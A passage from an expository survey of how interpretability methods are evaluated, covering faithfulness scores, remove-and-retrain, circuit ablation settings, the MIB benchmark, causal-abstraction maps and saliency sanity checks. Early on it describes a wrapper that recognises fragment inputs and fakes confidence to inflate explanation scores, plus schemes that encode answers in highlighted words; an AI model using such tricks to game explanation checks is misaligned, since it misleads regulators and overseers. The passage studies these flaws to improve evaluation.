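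The scores also depend on the model's starting confidence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.6, however good the explanation. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses normalised scores that allow fairer comparisons between models. Its normalised sufficiency, for which higher is better, measures how much better the named words do than an empty input. In the example it is 0.25 for a and 0 for c, which makes it clearer that c alone does no better than an empty input. Normalised sufficiency still ranks a above c, so it still conflicts with comprehensiveness.

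### Why removal can mislead

Removing inputs one at a time can miss the effect of redundant inputs. In the three-word text, removing either a or b alone changes nothing because the other is still there, but removing both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, would give both words a score of zero. A comprehensiveness test on single words would not catch this mistake, because it also removes one word at a time. If both methods remove words in the same way, the word that occlusion ranks first always has the highest comprehensiveness of any single word.

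Removal also produces unfamiliar texts, as deleting "store" from the apple sentence did, and the strangeness alone can change the model's output.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this second problem can distort the scores. They trained a detector to tell whole texts from highlighted words alone and from texts with the highlighted words missing. Then they wrapped the detector around an ordinary classifier:

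- For a whole text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual output.
- For the highlighted words alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the original answer.
- For a text without the highlighted words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that answer.

In their illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that a short review is positive, and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so the comprehensiveness of those words is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the confidence without them to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum possible.

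The wrapper left the predictions and explanations for whole texts unchanged, but it raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention (the weights a model gives to different words as it combines them) from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews. For integrated gradients on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness rose from 0.03 to 0.73. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on the film reviews, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Sufficiency improved less, partly because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident, on average, when given only the highlighted words from a film review.

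Removing the highlighted words does change the wrapped model's output, but this is a weak defence of the scores, because the model depends on those words only in damaged texts and the user wants an explanation of what it does with whole ones. A better defence is that the trick changes the model, so it would not help anyone cheat in a comparison of methods on one fixed model. The trick is more worrying when a company supplies both the model and the explanations, as a lender might do for a regulator. The experiment still matters for a fixed model, because it shows that good behaviour on whole texts does not determine behaviour on fragments, and the scores depend heavily on the fragments.

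### Removing inputs and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that trains new models on altered images so that the altered test images resemble their training data. The attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR removes the top fraction from each image, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures that model's accuracy on the altered test images. It then repeats this with larger fractions. The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method found the informative pixels.

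Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information than an unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data by removing the informative features last. Accuracy held steady until they began removing those features, after 75% of the inputs were gone.

Retraining takes a lot of computing power. Hooker and colleagues train five models for each method and each fraction, so comparing four methods at five fractions would take 100 training runs. That is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

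A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the user wants to explain. In the earlier example of the lender that records both monthly and annual salary, the model might use only the monthly figure. A faithful attribution would then put monthly salary first. ROAR would remove that column and train a new model, which could learn to use annual salary instead and be just as accurate, making the faithful attribution look worthless. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore better evidence of which features are informative in the dataset than of which features a particular model uses.

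Retraining also creates new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an attribution method marks the exact outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, also reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions. A method might therefore improve its ROAR results by smoothing its attribution maps, without describing the model any better.

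Two other proposals avoid training a new model for every explanation method. Hsia and colleagues describe one by Hase and colleagues, who add randomly masked copies of each example to the original training data. Because the model has then been trained on texts with missing words, researchers can test the same model that people will use, but only if the developer agrees to train it that way. The other proposal, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator model on masked texts and checks whether it can recover the answer from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores on EVAL-X with two simple schemes that used the choice of highlighted words as a code for the answer.

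### How much the scores conflict

Three studies have found conflicts among the scores researchers use to test faithfulness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still popular, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes them as widely recognised for reliability.

Chan and colleagues give an example that compares four attribution methods on one short film review. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on the "decision flip" score, which is the smallest share of words that an evaluator has to remove, in order of importance, to change the predicted class. Word omission, a form of occlusion, came first on sufficiency and last on decision flip.

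To find out which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with random numbers. They measured how often each score rated the real explanation as more faithful, and called this rate diagnosticity. They tested six scores on three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a simpler convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs for each combination.

| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
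|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: adding more important words raises the output more | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, share of words | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word only | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last score did so badly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so most pairs tied, and a tie counted as a failure.

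Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best on average and take little compute. But in about a quarter of pairs, these scores failed to rank the real explanation above random numbers, so they are weak evidence about a single explanation, such as the one for a particular defendant. Averages over thousands of texts could still separate two methods, provided the errors don't consistently favour one of them. Random numbers are also an easy comparison, and a score that can distinguish LIME from them may be unable to distinguish LIME from integrated gradients. For explanations in words, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds its comparisons from edited models, which gives a better basis for calling one explanation more faithful than another.

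Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three faithfulness scores on five tabular datasets. They explained each model with three attribution methods and four choices of reference input, and added random explanations as a control. The first score was the change in output after perturbing the top k features. The second tracked the model's performance as they perturbed features in order of importance. The third measured how closely a set of explanations resembled the other sets. The rankings from the three scores correlated little with one another.

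Some of that conflict is unsurprising, because resemblance to other methods measures agreement rather than faithfulness. The differences between the other two scores are more troubling, because both perturb important features and measure how much the model's predictions degrade.

Barr and colleagues then created a case where the explanations' order of quality was known. For a logistic regression, the correct attribution is each feature's weight multiplied by its value. They shuffled these attributions among a growing share of the data points. A good score should get steadily worse as the share grows, and only the score that tracked performance did.

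The top-k score was also sensitive to its settings. On a spam dataset, one reference input scored best for k up to 11, another for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k. Changing the method of perturbing features also changed the ranking, and with one method, random explanations scored above integrated gradients with a reference input of typical values.

The largest of the three comparisons is the LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applies 17 attribution and attention methods and 20 scores to images, 3D volumes and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness. On images, integrated gradients ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth across these eleven. One attention method came first on three of them and last on another.

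To measure the conflict, Klein and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For faithfulness on images, they found significantly closer agreement in an average of 44% of tests. The share ranged by method from 100% for Expected Gradients (a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs) to 0% for occlusion. With only eleven scores, the test can miss moderate agreement, so the other 56% don't prove that the rankings were random.

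Agreement between scores did not guarantee their quality either. The three scores for an explanation's complexity agreed in every test, but they all treat pixels separately, so they rate an explanation that highlights one compact region as more complex than one that highlights a few scattered pixels. Many people would find the compact region easier to understand.

Klein and colleagues suggest ranking the methods on each of many scores and reporting the spread of the ranks as well as the average. This is better than choosing one convenient score, but an average cannot show which scores are right, and it can hide differences between kinds of data. For example, they recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because it ranked well on faithfulness and stability, but on point clouds seven of the other 13 methods had a better average rank for faithfulness.

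### Rebuilding the model's outputs from the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that removes nothing. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's outputs from the explanation. Their procedure is as follows:

1. For each feature, draw a curve that gives the feature's contribution at each of its values. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the contributions in each bin.
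2. For a new case, read each feature's contribution from its curve, add the contributions together, and add a constant.
3. Compare these sums with the model's real outputs on cases that played no part in the explanation.

The score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average output scores 0.

On 13 real tabular datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME scored 0.540. Accumulated local effects (0.713) and partial dependence (0.702), which both produce curves directly, scored between them. Partial dependence plots the model's average output as one feature changes. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's score fell below zero, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

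The test avoids two of the earlier faults because it scores explanations on real cases rather than damaged inputs, and it keeps the original model instead of retraining it. But some of the explanations still depend on unlikely inputs. Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value and leaves the others alone, which can produce impossible combinations. On artificial data with strongly correlated features, its curves reproduced two models based on decision trees well (scores of 0.885 and 0.905) but a neural network much less well (0.541). Selbæk and Hammer suspect that unlikely inputs caused the difference, but they did not test this.

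A high score is also weaker evidence for an attribution method than it appears. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer drew curves from the model's own outputs, without using any explanation of the model, and fitted a weight to each curve. These scored 0.781 on average, compared with 0.823 for SHAP with fitted weights. Much of the score therefore comes from facts about the data that require no attribution method.

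They also compared their score with five established ones by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations and then shuffling them. A good score should rate the intact explanation above the damaged one, and theirs did so 96.7% of the time. Faithfulness correlation, a removal test, did best at 98.0%, though its lead over the new score was not statistically significant. It replaces random sets of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes as the attributions imply. Infidelity, which uses small random changes to the input, rated the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Like Chan and colleagues' comparison with random numbers, this experiment can rule out bad scores but cannot show that the others would rank two real methods correctly.

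The new test also has limits. It adds up separate contributions, so an explanation cannot score better for describing how features work together, as c does with a and b in the three-word example. It also needs features that mean the same thing in every case, such as income or age, so it is hard to apply to the words of a text. Finally, it evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so an applicant could not use it to check whether her own explanation is right.

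Redundant inputs also remain a problem. The lender's model uses only monthly salary, but an explanation that gave all the credit to annual salary would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, because annual salary is always twelve times monthly salary. A test could expose the mistake by changing one figure and not the other, but this would create an application that could never occur. Without looking inside the model, we therefore can't tell which figure it uses from realistic applications alone.

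## Testing accounts of a model's internals by intervention

A researcher who can change activations can separate the effects of two inputs that always occur together. To find out whether the lender's model uses monthly or annual salary, the researcher could run the model on a real application and replace only the signal from the monthly figure to the rest of the model. The application is still realistic, but the combination of signals inside the model may not be.

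Researchers can test a circuit similarly, by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still does its task. Miller and colleagues showed that this test involves six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads, neurons, sparse autoencoder features |
| Component: what to ablate | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (what one component sends to another), or a branch (a full path from input to output) |
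| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, the value from another input |
| Token positions | Every word, or only the words that the circuit names |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original sentence, or repair a run on an altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node can have side effects because it changes what every later component receives, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Ablating a branch is more specific still, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this is often impractical.

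The replacement value affects how much of the task the circuit has to perform. If researchers replace everything outside the apple-sentence circuit with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts that determine that the next word should be a name. If they use averages over similar sentences, the rest of the model still carries that information, and the circuit only has to select the right name.

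Direction and set combine to give four different tests:

| Sentence the model reads | What the researcher replaces | What should happen if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The circuit's activations, with altered values | The model loses the right answer |
| Altered | The circuit's activations, with original values | The right answer returns |
| Original | All other activations, with altered values | The model keeps the right answer |
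| Altered | All other activations, with original values | The right answer does not return |

A circuit can pass some of these tests and fail others. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer "Mary", a circuit containing only one of them still gives that answer when everything else is ablated, but ablating the circuit doesn't remove the answer because the other head still produces it. Tests with the same aim also differ in strictness. Restoring the circuit's original activations in an altered run lets its components send original signals to parts of the model outside the circuit, while ablating everything else in an original run can block those routes.

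### How the score of one published circuit changes

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was

logit difference recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

They had ablated nodes outside the circuit, replaced them with averages, and treated each word position separately. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings:

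- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With edges at specific positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, lowered it consistently.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it steadily. The original study had used about seven per template.
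- Sentences that name the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", scored higher than sentences in the order used so far.

A score above 100% means that the model prefers "Mary" more strongly when only the circuit is working than when the whole model is. This result is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their claim.

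A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across sentences before or after converting them to percentages of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1 (invented numbers). Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score.

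Percentages for single sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that even a good match on one sentence is very weak evidence that the circuit and the model use similar algorithms.

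The replacement value had an even clearer effect on a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When researchers ablate the whole model with averages, its accuracy is about a third, the same as random guessing. When they use activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, those activations push the model towards a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 0%. The circuit also scored 0% with activations from the other prompt, but did much better with averages. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit.

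Some of the six choices follow from the claim being tested. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the description names word positions, the test should distinguish between positions. The other choices partly define the task, so there may be no correct setting. Miller and colleagues showed this in two tiny models built to run known programs, where three discovery methods found the correct circuit perfectly once they used the kind of ablation by which that circuit was defined.

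### Keeping whole components or only the selected edges

If a circuit includes only one of the hundred edges leaving an attention head, an edge-level test keeps that edge and ablates the other 99. A source-level test keeps all hundred because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies test at the level of whole components, and they measured how much difference this makes.

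They tested the edges that their circuits for the copying task shared across all five word-frequency conditions. These edges gave the right answer on 12% to 62% of prompts at edge level, depending on the model, and on 51% to 99% at source level. The gap between the two levels was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

These figures come from a shared core, which leaves out many of each full circuit's edges. A full circuit that was already 90% accurate could gain at most 10 points. But the result shows that a source-level test can make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, so such a test is a poor way to check whether the chosen edges are enough.

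In the same study, the circuits' accuracy also depended on the replacement values. It was 42% to 96% when the researchers ablated the rest of the model with values from another prompt, as they had done to find the circuits. It was 14% to 68% with averages, and near chance in the larger models with zeros.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. It fixes the models, the sentences, the altered version of each sentence and the scoring formula. Part of the test data is private. For the apple-sentence task, the private data uses names and objects that never appear in the public data.

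MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. For example, if the logit difference is +3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and +1.5 for the circuit under test, the tested circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Wang and colleagues' formula would give the same circuit 50%, because it measures from a logit difference of zero instead of from the empty circuit.

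Most discovery methods rank edges by importance, and the researcher then decides how many to keep. To stop that decision from affecting the comparison, MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It then plots faithfulness against size and calculates two summary scores:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
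- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

CPR suits studies that look only for helpful parts, and CMD suits studies that look for every part with an effect.

The two scores can prefer different methods. In this invented example, both methods have a faithfulness of 0 at size 0:

| Size (share of edges) | Method A | Method B |
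|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MIB estimates areas with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. Summed over the three intervals, method A's CPR is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.915. Method B's is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.755, so A does better on this metric.

CMD uses the distance of each faithfulness value from 1. Method A's distances at the four sizes are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which give 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.265. Method B's are 1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which give 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.245, so B does better with the lower score. Method A's faithfulness of 1.2 at the third size helps it on CPR but hurts it on CMD, because 1.2 is further from 1 than Method B's 0.9.

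However, B's win may be due to numerical error. Method A's curve crosses f = 1 somewhere between sizes 0.1 and 0.5, so its distance from that line falls to zero and then rises again. The trapezoidal rule doesn't capture this because it uses only the distances at those two sizes. If the curve were straight between the measured points, A's true CMD would be about 0.208, and A would win on both scores. Testing more sizes reduces this error, so MIB's ten are better than the three in the example, but a narrow difference in CMD could still come from how the sizes are spaced.

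The areas also give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the horizontal axis, while circuits with 50% to 100% cover half of it. A method can therefore get an excellent CMD even if its smallest circuits, which are the easiest to study, do badly. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 small got exactly these scores, which makes the scores a more useful reference point than zero.

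### Which methods did best

MIB has four tasks: the apple-sentence task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses GPT-2 small only for the apple-sentence task because the model cannot do the other three, and a circuit for a task means little if the model cannot do the task.

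EAP-IG-inputs, a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), was the best method on average. Plain EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in the signal by a gradient, so it doesn't need a separate run of the model for each edge. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradient over several steps between the altered input and the original, as in integrated gradients. On the apple-sentence task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models.

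Patching every edge exactly sometimes did worse than these estimates. It had the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02), but in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, so they could run it on fewer examples. It also measures edges one at a time, and these measurements may be poor predictors of the effect of ablating many edges together.

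The choice between CPR and CMD mattered in practice too. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 on the multiple-choice task:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG, which ranks neurons instead of edges | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Information flow routes, which uses no interventions | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.74 |

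NAP-IG had the best CPR of any method on this task, 1.87, but one of the worst CMDs. The high CPR means that its circuits often favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. NAP-IG is therefore good at finding parts that help produce the right answer, but its circuits describe the model's actual behaviour poorly.

EAP-IG's first place also depends on the test. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer on 88% to 96% of prompts in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so on 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach even half of the full model's accuracy. The researchers point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. MIB did not include ACDC, and it compares the scores of two answers, which is easier than requiring the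 right word to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. A method's average rank on MIB may therefore be a poor guide for someone who needs a small circuit that works alone.

The choice of summary measure can change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared circuit sizes for the apple-sentence task in a model with standard training and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The standard model had the smaller circuit at a faithfulness target of 70%. At 90%, the robust model needed only 1,000 edges and the standard model 4,000, and at 95% they needed 2,000 and 16,000. Yet the area under the curve favoured the standard model, by 0.87 to 0.60, contradicting the results at the two higher targets.

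A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the sentences used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on the ordinary two-person sentences (0.33) than the circuit found on those sentences. All of these circuits are poor, which is surprising because MIB reported a CMD of 0.03 for EAP on the same model and task. MIB's formula could not produce a CMD that low if faithfulness were only 0.07 at 5% of edges, so the two studies must differ in their set-up.

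A circuit can be scored by how often it gives the right answer or by how often it gives the model's answer. The two scores can differ when the model makes mistakes, and Llama-3.1 gets 21% of MIB's harder science questions wrong. A circuit that answered those questions correctly would do the task better than the model but would be a worse explanation of it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores a circuit by how often it makes the same choice as the model, including when the model is wrong. This seems right for anyone who wants to explain errors, such as a developer looking for a fault.

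### The 2025 shared task and later entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported that the entries matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on most tests, but that there was no clear winner.

On CPR, the strongest entry averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. It scored 2.43 on the apple-sentence task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On CMD, the strongest entry repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. It then chose a mixture of edges that help the model and edges with a large effect in either direction. It scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5, but did worse than plain EAP for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice,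 scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

Many of the leading CMD scores on the apple-sentence task are now between 0.01 and 0.04, so this task no longer separates good methods well. The ranking is also incomplete because most teams did not enter every combination of model and task, and the competition did not compare running times.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the same benchmark to test an attribution method called RelP on Llama-3.1. It averaged the CMD over three random seeds and compared the result with the published scores of earlier methods. It reported only the best-performing variant of RelP, which can overstate how well a new method performs unless researchers choose the variant on separate data.

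CPR and CMD share a larger limitation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB tests where a circuit is but not whether researchers have correctly explained what its components do. A circuit could get a perfect score even if the researcher mislabeled every head in it.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

An alignment matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to places in the model, so it is a claim about what those components do. The theory behind alignments is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where a great many small quantities interact but a simpler model with a few large-scale variables may describe the whole.

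MIB's second track scores such claims by interchange-intervention accuracy. Mueller and colleagues give an example with addition, where the proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens digits:

1. Choose the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
2. Take two sums, 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which does not.
3. In the algorithm, work out 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, as in the other sum. The algorithm now predicts 32 instead of 42.
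4. Run the model on 17 + 25, but overwrite the chosen activations with their values from 30 + 47.
5. Count a success if the model answers 32.

The accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

The pairs have to be informative. If both sums had a carry, the algorithm would predict no change, and even an intervention on irrelevant activations would succeed. In MIB's addition data, half of the pairs are random, and about half of those require no change. The other half always require a change, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about a quarter of the time. In Gemma-2, the methods averaged 29% to 33% across layers, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. The best average in Llama-3.1 was 54%. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot find.

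The results were much better for multiple-choice questions, where the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The best method in Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search (DAS), averaged 77% for the position and 94% for the letter. DAS learns which directions in the activations (weighted mixtures of neurons) to swap. It learns them by maximising the same accuracy on training examples, so its high rank is unsurprising.

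Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons (the individual numbers in an activation). The researchers selected the relevant neurons and features with the same procedure and ran 16 comparisons across different models and variables. Neurons had the higher average score across layers in all 16, though by only one point in two of them. For example, neurons averaged 66% and features 58% for the position of the right answer in Llama-3.1.

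This is strong evidence against choosing those autoencoders to locate a concept the researcher can already name and has labelled data for. It is weaker evidence against using them to discover concepts nobody has thought of, because every comparison started from a known variable. The study also used publicly available autoencoders, and others might do better.

This track includes only examples where the model answers both the original and the altered prompt correctly. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the proposed algorithm explains the model's correct answers, but the model's mistakes may have a different cause.

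### Maps that can make any algorithm fit

One team entered this track of the 2025 competition. Its two methods extend DAS by letting it mix activations non-linearly during training. For Llama-3.1, accuracy rose from 75% to 83–84% on questions about a city's continent and from 58% to 70% on questions about its country. However, Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may find a variable that the model does not contain.

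An alignment map translates between a model's activations and an algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, an alignment map of unlimited complexity can match any neural network to any algorithm.

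A model that has memorised the answer to every sum shows why this is plausible. Suppose each sum produces a different activation. A powerful enough map could identify the activation for 17 + 25, look up whether that sum has a carry, and output "carry = 1". When the researcher changes the carry to 0, the map could translate this into whichever activation makes the model answer 32. The test would succeed every time, even though only the map computes the carry.

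Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this trick, but it assumes that the model represents concepts linearly. If the model stores the carry nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers who drop the restriction have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the map. If two maps reach similar accuracy, the simpler one is better evidence that the variable is in the model, because less of its accuracy could come from the map itself. In the competition, the simpler of the two non-linear methods did about as well as the more complex one on the city questions.

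### Interventions that wake dormant pathways

A simple linear map can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that swapping one direction in an activation can change the model's answer through a pathway that is normally dormant. An invented example with two numbers, a and b, shows how:

- The number a is +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later component reads it.
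- The number b is 0 on every ordinary sentence. If it were not 0, later components would read it, and a negative value would favour "John".
- The model gets its real answer by another route.

The activation (a, b) is (1, 0) on the original sentence and (−1, 0) on the altered one. Suppose a method such as DAS selects the direction a + b. The patch changes a + b from 1 to −1, its value on the altered sentence, and leaves a − b at 1, so a becomes 0 and b becomes −1. Because b is now negative, the model moves towards "John", as the researcher predicted. In ordinary runs, a has no effect on the output and b never changes, so this direction does not carry the name to the output, although the intervention appears to show that it does.

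Other patches expose the problem. Swapping a alone changes nothing because no later component reads it, and swapping b alone changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping both also changes nothing, so the patch on part of the activation has an effect that a patch on the whole does not.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that seem intuitively correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how their critics had trained and evaluated DAS.

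The two sides partly want different things from an explanation. In the two-number example, the patch does push the model towards "John", so an engineer who only wants to steer the answer can use it. But it gives a false account of how the model normally chooses a name. Anyone who claims to explain the model's normal behaviour should patch the whole activation as well as the selected direction, and check whether the patched values ever occur in ordinary runs. The whole-activation test is not decisive by itself, because a real activation may hold several variables whose effects cancel. If no ordinary sentence produces the patched value of b, that is more direct evidence that the patch misrepresents how the model normally works.

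## Running controls with scrambled models and simple rivals

Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm, so a high score may come from the method rather than the model. One check is to run the same method on a model that has learned nothing. If the method explains that model equally well, its explanation of the real model does not reflect what the real model learned. For this randomised control, researchers usually keep the architecture and replace the trained weights with random numbers.

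Some researchers compare the two explanations, and others compare only their scores. Comparing only scores can miss differences between the explanations, because a sparse autoencoder can find completely different features in two models and get the same score for both.

### Saliency maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution that shows which pixels of an image mattered to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known randomised control for these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They start from a linear model, whose gradient is its weights, so different weights give a different explanation. A method whose map stays the same when the weights change can't help debug the model.

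One test scrambles the model's weights in three ways: all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time with the rest intact. A second test compares the original model with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Both methods had done well on other measures of quality.

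*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do react to scrambling. For integrated gradients on an image classifier, randomizing the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the original and new maps almost to zero. But the paper also suggests that scrambling may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a map could therefore be noise.

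The result also depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a scrambled network may respond mainly to that object, and its map will look like the trained network's. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its map looked different from the scrambled network's. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

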